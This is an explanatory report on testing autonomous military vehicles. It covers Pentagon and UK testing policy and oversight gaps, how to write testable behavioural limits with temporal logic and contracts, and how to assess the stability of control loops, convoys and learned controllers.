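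In the table below, "binding" means compulsory for people inside the organisation. None of these documents is a statute or treaty, and none requires anyone to meet a stated failure rate.

| Document | Status | Does it cover unarmed systems? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding | No |
| US Instruction 5000.89 | Binding | Yes |
| US testing guidebook, 2025 | Guidance | Yes, if they act physically |
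| UK JSP 936 | Binding where it uses "must", guidance where it uses "should" | Yes, if they use AI |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Policy | Yes |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Policy | Yes |
| European Defence Agency white paper, 2025 | Guidance | Yes |

### Who checks American systems

The Pentagon also has six tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memorandum, which include verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects told the GAO that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously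 monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Still, monitoring is hard to add late because engineers have to build in a way to record what the system does.

The GAO's review director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the tenets are in a memorandum rather than a department instruction. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

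The office that oversees operational testing has shrunk too. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Under Directive 3000.09, this office decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs.

Meanwhile the department has been trying to move faster. In January 2026 it announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. That month Hegseth told it to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project extends to unarmed systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army's plan for the project would speed up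 fielding of resupply boats and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

The project also affects who does the testing. According to the article, the project's lead office will probably handle developmental testing, although it also recommends where the department should invest. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would go further by giving a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. The armed services already run such tests on equipment they intend to use, so this would not be entirely new. Much depends on whether an office outside the command has enough people to examine the results.

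Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Pentagon leaders set deadlines in December for forming the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional backing for the plan as doubtful.

### Faster fielding or more independent testing?

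People who want faster fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. While testers examine a driverless truck, soldiers keep driving ordinary trucks along mined roads. In a September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, units must also accept relevant test results from elsewhere in government, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum doesn't cover supply trucks, but its reasoning could apply to them.

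Another argument is that people learn things from real use that they cannot learn on a test range. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the department buys in quantity, and promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". Exercises are a good way to find out whether a robot gets stuck in mud, but they often miss rare failures. A truck that fails dangerously on 1 run in 100 has about a 60% chance of completing 50 runs without showing the fault.

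The two sides need to compare the injuries that testing would prevent with those that the delay would allow. Suppose a driverless truck would prevent one serious injury a month, so that a three-month delay for testing would allow three injuries. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the truck has a hidden fault that would injure 20 people before anyone noticed, and that testing would certainly find it. Testing would then prevent two injuries on average, so the army should field the truck at once. If the chance of a fault were 20%, testing would prevent four on average, and the army should wait.

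Someone has to estimate the chance beforehand, and an office that has promised to deliver trucks quickly has a motive to estimate low. This is the best argument for independent testers, and it holds even if they work quickly. Independent testers are biased too, because they are more likely to be blamed for a fault they missed than for injuries that happened while they were testing. The department could reduce the delay by giving them more staff and bringing them in earlier, as its own instruction requires. Cutting the office that oversees operational testing makes this harder.

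As a possible compromise, Hegseth's memorandum also tells officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, while the longer-term paperwork continues. For example, a supply truck could start with 30 days on one cleared lane, at walking pace and with no troops on foot nearby. These limits would reduce the harm from a hidden fault, and each run would add to the evidence. But somebody would have to check that the truck kept to the conditions and record what went wrong. Three of the ten officials in the GAO's review could not confirm this kind of monitoring.

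## How is a limit on behaviour written so that it can be tested?

A limit is testable if two people who watch the same run with the same instruments must agree on whether the system stayed within it. Requirements for autonomous behaviour often do not meet this standard. The Department of Defense gives the example of a team of engineers, none of them specialists in autonomy, writing requirements for a robot arm that has to avoid nearby objects while grasping a tool.

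A team writes that a robotic arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. The tool is an object, so no arm can meet both requirements. The team might then ban contact only with listed objects, but no list can include everything that may enter the workspace. If a technician's hand were not listed, an arm that hit it would still comply. If the team keeps adding detail, the designer of the autonomy has nothing left to decide. The team might instead delete all but the most general requirements on behaviour as untestable, but then the designer has too little guidance.

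A better version would let the gripper touch the tool and require the arm to stay at least 2 cm from everything else. Testers can measure that distance, and the rule covers unlisted objects and lets the designer choose the arm's path. It still needs another exception for the bench, because the gripper has to come within 2 cm of the bench to pick up a tool from it.

The Department of Defense advises teams to write what a system should do rather than how, unless the method itself matters. For example, a rule that the driver must check the mirrors before reversing makes no sense for a truck with cameras on every side. Teams also have to write down rules that human drivers would infer without being told, such as not taking a short cut through a field hospital.

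### The parts of a testable limit

"Keep to the lane" is a clear order to a driver, but a tester can't score it. For the truck in the 6 m cleared lane, a complete limit might have these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Distance of the truck's centre from the lane's centreline |
| Value | No more than 1.75 m |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, dry ground, speed up to 10 m/s |
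| Assumed noise and disturbance | Position error up to 0.10 m; sideways push from ruts up to 0.05 m per turn of the decision loop |
| Response time | 5 s from the loss of the position fix |
| Permitted failure probability | 1 in 1,000 per trip |
| Action when an assumption fails | Stop and alert the operator |

It is easy to limit the wrong quantity. The 1.75 m figure holds only if the truck points straight along the lane. If a truck 10 m long points two degrees off, its corners reach about 1.42 m to each side of its centre instead of 1.25 m, and one crosses the edge of the lane when the truck's centre is only 1.58 m from the middle of the lane. An engineer worried about mines could limit the position of the outermost wheel instead, or limit the heading as well as the offset.

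Testers also need to measure the deviation independently, because any constant error in the truck's position sensor will appear in its log. If their survey equipment is accurate to 0.05 m, they should pass only runs with a measured deviation of 1.70 m or less.

A failure probability means little unless it is given per kilometre, per trip or per some other unit. A truck that leaves the lane once in 1,000 km does so on about 1 in 100 trips of 10 km, ten times the rate in the table.

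NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) requires engineers to fill in several of these parts separately. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, lists the fields in order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. A requirement for the truck might read: "In driving mode, when the position fix is lost, the truck shall, with probability at least 0.999, within 5 seconds, satisfy speed = 0." The tool then translates the sentence into formal logic. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed four of their own projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) and concluded that FRET is suited to drawing out and understanding requirements.

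According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), however, only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. A requirement is still valid without the timing, the conditions or the probability. The format also has no separate field for sensor noise or for what the truck should do when an assumption fails, so engineers must remember to include both.

### Limits that unfold over time

*Signal temporal logic* is a notation for requirements about quantities that change over time, such as the truck's offset or speed. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, sets out the standard definitions. The basic unit is a condition that some function of the signals is at least zero. Engineers combine such conditions with "not", "and" and "until", and derive "eventually" and "always" from these. The lane limit becomes:

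always ( 1.75 − |offset| ≥ 0 )

Here |offset| is the distance from the centreline in metres, on either side. The rule for a lost position fix becomes:

always ( fix lost → eventually, within 5 s, speed = 0 )

The arrow means "if so, then". Writing the rule this way exposes two gaps. A truck without a fix could satisfy the formula by stopping for a moment at least every five seconds and driving the rest of the time, so the engineer should add that the speed stays at zero until the fix returns. The rule would also force a stop when the fix drops out for only a tenth of a second, so it should perhaps apply only to losses longer than half a second.

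Such choices can be hard to notice in ordinary English. An example in *ClarifySTL* (2026) concerns a car's automatic transmission: above a certain road speed, the engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". This could mean that the engine speed must stay below 2,700 rpm for the whole four seconds, or must fall below it by the end of them. The paper's tool uses a language model to clarify requirements with the engineer before it writes the formula.

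The truck's two limits also affect each other. Suppose the truck is 0.40 m from the centreline and angled two degrees away from it, travelling at 10 m/s, when it loses its fix and can no longer correct its course. If it brakes evenly for five seconds, it rolls 25 m, drifts 0.87 m sideways and stops 1.27 m from the centreline. If it continues at full speed for three seconds and then brakes hard for two, it rolls 40 m, drifts 1.40 m and stops 1.80 m from the centreline. Both stops meet the five-second rule, but the second breaks the lane limit.

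Some conflicts between requirements are harder to spot than the robot arm's. Suppose a second rule says the truck must never stop on a stretch of road that the enemy can see. This rule is logically consistent with the five-second rule, because the truck can obey both on any run where it keeps its fix. But no truck can guarantee to obey both if the enemy can jam the signal on the exposed stretch. FRET can check for this problem, which engineers call *unrealisability*. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes checking consistency efficiently as an important open problem for sets of requirements in this notation.

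The same paper cautions that language models make errors when translating requirements into logic and need close human supervision. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses them to draft the formulas from which it generates dangerous traffic situations. A faulty formula there wastes a simulated test. It does more harm in a requirement, because a truck could pass every test even though the tests check the wrong rule.

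### By how much did it pass?

A formula can yield a number as well as a pass or fail. For the lane limit, a computer calculates 1.75 − |offset| at every moment of the run and keeps the smallest value as the *margin score*. A run with a largest deviation of 1.2 m scores 1.75 − 1.2 = 0.55 m and passes, while a run with a largest deviation of 1.9 m scores −0.15 m and fails. Researchers usually call this score "robustness", a word that has a broader meaning elsewhere.

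The score for an "always" requirement is the worst value over the period. The score for an "eventually" requirement is the best value, because meeting the requirement once is enough. When two requirements are joined by "and", the score is the lower of their two scores.

The score helps testers decide what to test next. If the truck scores 0.55 m on gravel and 0.05 m on wet grass, it has passed both times, but the testers should probably spend the next day on wet grass. A score of 0.55 m also means that the recorded path could be wrong by up to 0.55 m at every moment and the truck would still have stayed within the limit.

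However, the score reflects only the worst moment. A truck that swerves to 1.7 m once gets the same 0.05 m as one that drives the whole route at 1.7 m. Scores in different units are also hard to combine. If the truck has 0.55 m to spare in the lane and stops with 1 s to spare, neither margin can be called the lower. An engineer can divide each margin by its limit, which gives 31% and 20%, but this assumes that a fifth of the stopping-time limit matters as much as a fifth of the lane limit.

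### Contracts between components

Different companies may supply the truck's position sensor and its steering software, and each needs to know what to deliver. An *assume-guarantee contract* pairs the conditions that a component needs with the result that it must then produce. For the truck, two contracts might be:

- Position sensor: if nobody is jamming or faking the satellite signal, the position error is at most 0.10 m.
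- Steering controller: if the position error is at most 0.10 m and the ground is dry, the measured offset stays within 1.20 m.

Together they guarantee that, on dry ground and with a genuine, unjammed signal, the true offset stays within 1.20 + 0.10 = 1.30 m, which leaves 0.45 m to spare.

If an opponent sends false satellite signals and the position error grows to 2 m, the controller may still hold the measured offset within 1.20 m. Its log will look normal, but the truck could be 3.20 m from the centreline. Neither component has broken its contract, because the assumptions of both are false.

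*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) gives a contract three possible results: "active" if the assumptions hold and the component delivers, "fail" if the assumptions hold and it doesn't, and "idle" if the assumptions are false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, follows the usual logical convention that a run satisfies a contract whenever the assumptions are false. This merges "idle" with "active", which can mislead people. Suppose a truck's contract requires it to stay in its lane. In 100 runs, jamming makes the assumptions false in 40, and the truck stays in its lane in 57 of the others and leaves it in three. By this convention the truck satisfied its contract in 97% of runs, but that figure includes the 40 jammed runs regardless of what the truck did in them. When the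 assumptions held, it succeeded in 57 of 60 runs, or 95%. A test report should give all three counts.

Each component must also allow for the tolerances of the components it works with. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor that commands a speed and a vehicle that follows the command with some error. Suppose a truck is 30 m from an obstacle, must stay at least 10 m from it, and receives a new command every two seconds. The highest safe speed is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 m/s. If the truck's actual speed can differ from the command by 0.5 m/s, the supervisor may command no more than 9.5 m/s. The tolerance also raises the minimum command. If the truck must travel at 1 m/s or more on a clear road, the supervisor must command at least 1.5 m/s.

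Teams that test each part only against the mission can miss these allowances. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) examines this risk by running a simulated warehouse robot on camera observations as old as the perception contract allows. This is a sensible way to test any contract, because a supplier may deliver the worst performance the contract permits.

The hardest assumptions to manage are those nobody has written down. Graebener and colleagues give an example loosely based on Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 race. Alice approached a junction where other cars were waiting, and braked to give way. Braking tilted its laser scanners towards the ground, so they no longer detected the cars. When Alice stopped, the scanners levelled out and detected the cars again, but the software treated them as new arrivals and drove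 Alice into the junction ahead of them.

In the researchers' model, the perception component's contract requires it to detect the cars correctly as long as visibility is good. Visibility was good when it failed to do so, so it broke its contract. The planner only worked out Alice's place in the queue from the cars reported to it. The researchers note that such a failure can mean either that the component is faulty or that its contract omits a condition. Here the contract omitted the condition that the scanners must be level, and the vehicle's own braking tilted them. Testing the scanners on a stationary vehicle would not have revealed the problem.

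Such omissions are common in research too. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on software-controlled machines. It found that researchers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting conditions. The truck's lane limit, for example, might apply only if the truck enters the lane within 0.50 m of the centreline. The survey left out security research, so it provides little evidence about assumptions that there is no jamming, which an opponent would most like to break.

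### What is hard to write down

British policy distinguishes limits on place, time and function. Limits on place and time are usually the easiest to write, while orders that call for judgement are much harder to turn into limits. Barron Associates, an American engineering company, met this difficulty in an Air Force-funded project, from about 2014, on surveillance drones. The project's poster lists contracts by layer of control. In the lower layers, the drone must follow commands and stay stable, and above them it must keep a safe position and track its path. The entry for the top layer, which apparently plans the mission, is only "TBD (Mission specific?)".

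The instruction "avoid drawing attention" is hard to test. An engineer can replace it with measurable limits, such as no lights and no more than 50 decibels at 200 m, but a truck could meet both and still raise a column of dust that people can see for miles. The engineer can add a limit on dust, but an observer may still notice something that isn't on the list. What attracts attention also depends on who is watching and where. A silent, unlit truck that is discreet in an empty desert would stand out on a busy road.

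"Take a sensible route" is slightly easier, because people can often agree on which routes are not sensible. The engineer can forbid bridges rated below the truck's weight and any route that takes more than twice as long as the quickest one. Experienced drivers could then score the truck's remaining routes alongside human planners' routes, without knowing which is which, and the army could require the truck's average score to be at least as high as the humans'. This is testable, but it measures the drivers' opinions, and they might mark down a good route because it is unfamiliar.

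Hard limits and scored judgements should stay separate, since a good average for route choice could otherwise hide one crossing of a weak bridge.

### When stopping is the wrong action

The last row of the table, the action to take when an assumption fails, may be the hardest to fill in. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for British defence teams, suggests that a system might switch to a predefined safe mode or refer the problem to a human operator. A civilian car's safe mode is usually to pull over and stop. A cargo drone must instead hover, land or fly back, and each of these may be dangerous in some places.

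Stopping can be dangerous for a truck too. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), which discusses a RAND study of army convoys, explains that if one automated truck halts at an obstacle it can't handle, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. The study recommended keeping a soldier in the driver's seat of each following truck as an interim measure. This would put 28% fewer soldiers at risk than current practice, compared with 78% fewer for a convoy with nobody aboard.

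Opponents can also trigger a safe mode on purpose. Bates and Akram (2020), in *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications*, assessed attacks on driverless supply vehicles in a desert war zone. In one of the attacks they rated most serious, a person walks in front of the vehicle, which stops and is then easy to capture. They warn that an enemy could also exploit a vehicle that always returns to base or refuses to move until it is fully working.

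Possible countermeasures include vehicles that don't stop for people in certain zones, or that stop only for people who show signs of surrender, but both have problems. A truck that drives on could kill a civilian or a friendly soldier. For a truck that carries only water, losing the load is clearly the lesser harm, so the army should keep the rule about stopping for people and make capture less damaging, for example by keeping sensitive data off the truck.

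A lost position fix leaves more room for compromise. Suppose the truck can continue by counting wheel turns, and its sideways error grows by 2 cm for every metre it travels. If it starts 0.40 m from the centreline, it has 1.35 m of margin left, which it would use up in about 67 m. The engineer might let it continue slowly, at 3 m/s, for up to 60 m to reach cover. Travelling 60 m takes 20 seconds, so this limit would replace the five-second rule on exposed stretches. The new limit would be just as testable, provided somebody has measured how fast the error grows on that ground.

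The truck still has to choose between the two rules. An acoustic gunfire sensor will raise false alarms, and an operator may be out of contact, especially if the opponent is also jamming the radio. A commander may therefore have to choose a rule for each stretch of the route before departure, such as stopping within five seconds in the mined lane and creeping to cover on the open road below the ridge.

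## How is the stability of a decision loop evaluated?

A truck can stay within its 1.75 m limit throughout a short test and still be unsafe, because each correction may leave it slightly further off than the last. Engineers therefore also check whether the decision loop is *stable*, meaning that small errors stay small as the loop repeats. More exactly, a loop is stable if, for any tolerance above zero, the error never exceeds that tolerance as long as it starts small enough. The loop is *asymptotically stable* if small errors also shrink towards zero.

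The steering rule for the truck in the 6 m lane removes half of the offset on each turn. Without noise or ruts, an offset of 0.40 m becomes 0.20 m and then 0.10 m, so the loop is asymptotically stable. If the rule removed twice the offset, the truck would keep swinging between 0.40 m right and 0.40 m left, which is stable but not asymptotically stable. If it removed two and a half times the offset, the truck would swing from 0.40 m right to 0.60 m left, 0.90 m right and 1.35 m left, then leave the lane on the next swing. With continuing noise, the error in a stable loop never settles at exactly zero, so engineers must also calculate how large it can remain.

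### An error measure that keeps falling

For most real vehicles, nobody can write a formula for the path they will take. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without such a formula. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) explains the method using a pendulum slowed by friction. The pendulum's height and speed both rise and fall, but its total energy never rises, and friction reduces that energy whenever the pendulum moves. The pendulum must therefore come to rest, almost always hanging straight down.

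A *Lyapunov function* is any quantity that, like this energy, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases. If it falls at every step until the system reaches the target, the loop is asymptotically stable. For the simple steering rule, the square of the offset works because it drops to a quarter of its value at each step.

The offset alone does not work for a truck that has to change its heading first. A truck that is 0.40 m right of centre and points two degrees further right drifts outwards at 0.35 m/s, so its offset grows before the steering can bring it back. Suppose the steering changes this drift as follows, in metres and seconds:

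sideways acceleration = −offset − 2 × drift speed

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = offset² + drift speed². Its rate of change is 2 × drift speed × (offset + sideways acceleration), which equals −4 × drift speed² and so is never positive. At the start, V is 0.40² + 0.35² = 0.28. Since V cannot rise, the offset can never exceed the square root of 0.28, or 0.53 m. The actual peak is 0.47 m, but the engineer can find the 0.53 m limit without calculating the truck's path.

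V stops falling for an instant whenever the drift speed is zero, even if the truck is off centre. The truck cannot stay there, because the steering immediately starts to move it back. LaSalle's theorem makes this argument rigorous, so the loop is still asymptotically stable.

Many such proofs hold only near the target. In one of Tedrake's examples, an error x changes at the rate −x + x³. The first term reduces the error and the second increases it. An error that starts at 0.9 shrinks to zero, but one that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. The *region of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the error dies out, is between −1 and 1. If the second term could be up to 1.5 times as strong, the guaranteed region shrinks to between about −0.82 and 0.82, so an error that starts at 0.9 is no longer guaranteed to die out.

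To allow for this kind of uncertainty, engineers look for a *common Lyapunov function*, which falls for every possible value of the uncertain quantity, such as the weight of a truck's load or the grip of its tyres. Anyone who claims that a truck is stable should therefore state which starting errors, loads and surfaces the claim covers.

### How much delay can steering tolerate?

Suppose the truck steadily corrects its offset x, but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

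x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Here x′ is the rate at which the offset changes, and k is the strength of the correction. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) shows that the error dies out only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and does so without oscillating only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If k is 0.5 per second, these limits correspond to delays of 3.14 s and 0.74 s.

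The table shows what happens to a truck that starts with a steady offset of 0.40 m to the right.

| Delay | kτ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.3 | Returns smoothly, halving the offset in about a second |
| 2 s | 1.0 | Swings to 0.20 m left, then 0.09 m right, and settles |
| 3.2 s | 1.6 | Swings to 0.44 m left, then 0.45 m right, and keeps growing |

At the upper threshold, the truck weaves indefinitely in a cycle four times as long as the delay (*Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*, 2022). Each correction takes effect a quarter of a cycle late. The truck computes its strongest correction when it is furthest from the centre line but applies it while crossing the line, which pushes the truck just as far out on the other side. With a delay of 3.14 s, one cycle takes about 12.6 s, or 126 m of road at 10 m/s. If a truck weaves with a period about four times its known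 delay, the delay is a likely cause.

A short test can miss an instability that grows slowly. With a 3.2 s delay, the swings grow by only about 5% per cycle, so the truck would drive for nearly six minutes, and more than 3 km, before it was 1.75 m off centre. In a two-minute test, its offset would peak at about 0.7 m, and it would pass with more than a metre to spare. Testers would have to compare successive swings to notice the instability.

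The obvious remedy is a weaker correction. If k is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the truck with a 3.2 s delay returns smoothly but takes about five seconds to halve its offset. In this equation, a little delay can speed up the return because the controller acts on an older and larger error. Wang shows that the error dies out fastest when kτ is exactly 1/e. This benefit is not safe to rely on in a real truck, which also needs time to change its heading and therefore tolerates less delay than the equation suggests.

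Software often reduces noise by averaging recent measurements, but this also adds delay because the average includes older data. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) covers averages of this kind. When the weight given to each measurement fades exponentially with age, the truck avoids oscillation only if k times the average age is at most 1/4. With k at 0.5 per second, the average age of the data can be no more than half a second.

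### Stability in a convoy

A convoy can be unstable even if every truck in it is stable by itself. A convoy is *string stable* if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. If each follower amplifies spacing errors by 10%, a 1 m error grows to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 m at the tenth follower, but if each reduces them by 10%, it shrinks to 0.35 m. Freedberg reported for Breaking Defense that the Army's 2020 convoy concept had a soldier drive the first truck, with up to nine autonomous trucks behind it.

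Most of the evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the stability conditions for a simple model in which each vehicle sets its speed by the gap ahead. A single follower in this model is stable at any time gap. A convoy is string stable, meaning that disturbances do not grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle, only if the time gap is at least twice the response time (roughly how long a vehicle takes to adjust its speed).

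A truck with a response time of 1 s would therefore have to stay 2 s behind the truck ahead, or 20 m at 10 m/s. If every truck followed at 1 s instead, speed changes that repeat about every nine seconds would grow by 15% at each truck and more than triple by the ninth follower. The 2 s spacing makes a ten-truck convoy 90 m longer than the 1 s spacing would.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) measured this growth on the road. A computer drove the lead car, a modified Ford, so that it would brake precisely. Seven cars of one model followed in a single lane, with cruise control set to its shortest gap. Once all eight were travelling steadily at 50 mph, the leader slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front, until the seventh fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise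 control worked, and its driver had to take over. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per follower.

The team also tested seven car models in pairs over more than 1,200 miles and fitted a mathematical model to each. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap settings. For the eight-car convoy, the fitted model predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph. Simulations based on two-vehicle tests may therefore underestimate how much a slowdown grows along a longer convoy.

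Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial cruise control is generally not string stable, because manufacturers favour a smooth ride and accept slow responses. In one trial they review, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and groups of more than three or four became too unstable. Army trucks would not necessarily behave the same way, because their designers can choose faster responses and the trucks can also send each other radio signals when they brake.

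Two experiments suggest that better designs achieve string stability. In *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025), all three controllers were string stable, both when the vehicles started from rest and when the leader changed speed. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports the same result for vehicles that each used information from two or three vehicles ahead. Its measured spacing errors differed from the simulated ones, possibly because of sensor errors, uneven wheel friction and the wireless link.

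Sideways errors can also build up, which matters more in a cleared lane. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons*, simulated convoys in which each vehicle steers along the path of the one in front. In such a convoy, each vehicle can add its own error to the errors of all those ahead. If each truck added 0.2 m in the same direction, the ninth would be 1.8 m off centre and would leave the 6 m lane.

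The errors did not accumulate when every vehicle received the planned path by radio and followed it directly. But an opponent can jam a radio, so it would be safer to load the path into each vehicle before departure, although the vehicles would then need another way to share any detour.

### Switching between modes

Most systems have several modes, and switching between two stable modes can be unstable. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a truck has these modes:

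- *Recentre* removes the offset in one turn of the decision loop, but leaves the truck pointing 2° off for every 0.1 m it corrected.
- *Straighten* removes the angle in one turn, but lets the truck drift 0.1 m sideways for every degree it corrected.

Each mode also removes the error it left behind if it runs for a second turn. A truck that starts 0.1 m off centre and stays in either mode is back on course within two turns. But if the truck changes mode on every turn, its offset doubles every two turns. Recentring leaves it 2° off heading, straightening then leaves it 0.2 m off centre, and the next two turns leave it 4° off heading and then 0.4 m off centre.

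Testers who tried each switch once would miss this, because the truck settles after any single switch. A table of permitted switches would not reveal the problem either, because it does not show how soon one switch may follow another.

If engineers can find one Lyapunov function that falls in both modes, the truck can switch between them any number of times, at any rate. No such function exists here, so they need a *minimum dwell time*, the shortest time the truck must stay in a mode before leaving it. Two turns are enough in this example. If a turn takes half a second, the truck must wait one second, and travel 10 m, between mode changes. Engineers would probably exempt emergency stops, but should then require the truck to stay stopped for a while, since rapid stopping and starting could cause the same problem.

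Route planners can alternate too. Suppose a truck is near a fork where the northern route takes 30 minutes and the southern one 31. The planner updates both estimates every minute, and each can be wrong by up to two minutes. It may keep turning the truck round towards whichever route currently looks quicker, so that the truck never gets far from the fork.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a rule that the system changes its choice only when the alternative is better by a set amount. A household thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. The truck's planner might change route only if the other route looks at least five minutes quicker. Because the difference between the two estimates can be wrong by at most four minutes, errors alone cannot make the truck switch back and forth. However, the truck may miss a real saving of almost nine minutes.

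A small hysteresis threshold does not help if the trucks themselves cause the difference in journey times. Suppose ten trucks share traffic reports, and each truck on a route adds a minute to every journey on that route. When all ten go north, the southern route looks about ten minutes quicker, so they all go south, and then the northern route looks quicker. A larger threshold would stop this switching, but the planner would then ignore some real blockages. Letting only a few trucks change route at a time would be better.

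### What testers examine at each stage

The Department of Defense guidebook divides the loop into observe, orient, decide and act stages and lists what testers should examine at each. The last column of the table below adds how each stage can affect stability.

| Stage | What testers examine | Possible effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sensor noise, bias, resolution and calibration; sensitivity to the surroundings; sensor failures, and whether the system notices them | Old or wrong measurements cause late or wrong corrections |
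| Orient | How well sensor data support the system's picture of its surroundings; how much success depends on initial settings; how the picture changes with experience | A picture that keeps changing leads to changing decisions |
| Decide | How the system settles conflicts between behaviours; its use of time, energy and memory; its response to abnormal conditions | Conflicting behaviours can alternate, and an overloaded computer adds delay |
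| Act | Environmental limits; failure rates; backup equipment; stability of the control system | A heavy load or slippery ground changes how the truck responds |

The guidebook's breakdown lists topics but sets no pass marks. It lists control-system stability only under "act", although problems at any stage can make the loop unstable. For example, if each of the four stages adds 0.8 s of delay and k is 0.5 per second, one delay alone would give a kτ of 0.4, and the truck would settle after a barely noticeable oscillation. All four delays together total 3.2 s, which raises kτ to 1.6 and makes the oscillations grow.

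### Loops with learned components

There appears to be no accepted measure of stability for a whole decision loop that includes learned components. To prove stability with Lyapunov's method, engineers need equations for everything in the loop. They have good equations for a truck's steering, but none that describe every scene its camera might record and the output a neural network will produce for each one.

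Researchers have made more progress with learned controllers, which they can check by training a second neural network as a Lyapunov function. Training adjusts both networks until the function falls at a sample of states. A separate program, the *falsifier*, then searches for a state at which the function rises. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. The proof is complete only when the falsifier can show that no such state exists in the chosen region, because even with a large sample, the function might rise at a point between the samples. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising this approach.

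Recent work tries to relax the assumptions that a machine's equations are known and that no outside disturbances act on it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) handles unknown equations by learning a model of the machine from recorded data, then training and verifying the controller and Lyapunov function together. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for outside disturbances by requiring the function to fall for every disturbance in the permitted range, which makes both training and proof harder. The paper uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, and its verification program repeatedly divides the region into smaller pieces until it can decide whether the condition holds in each one.

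Verification software is improving as well. *Hyperlyve* (2026) offers exact stability certificates for deep networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a problem in which competing programs must prove that a learned controller for a small drone is stable within a set region.

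The drone in this problem moves in only two dimensions, and a small neural network approximates its equations of motion, so a successful proof applies to the approximation. To extend the proof to a real drone, engineers would have to show that the approximation's error stays within a known limit, including in gusts and with a swinging load. The controllers in the work on disturbances also receive the machine's state directly, whereas a truck has to estimate its state from camera images and other sensor data. If a learned detector misplaces the edge of the lane, the truck will steer towards the wrong place even if the steering proof is valid.

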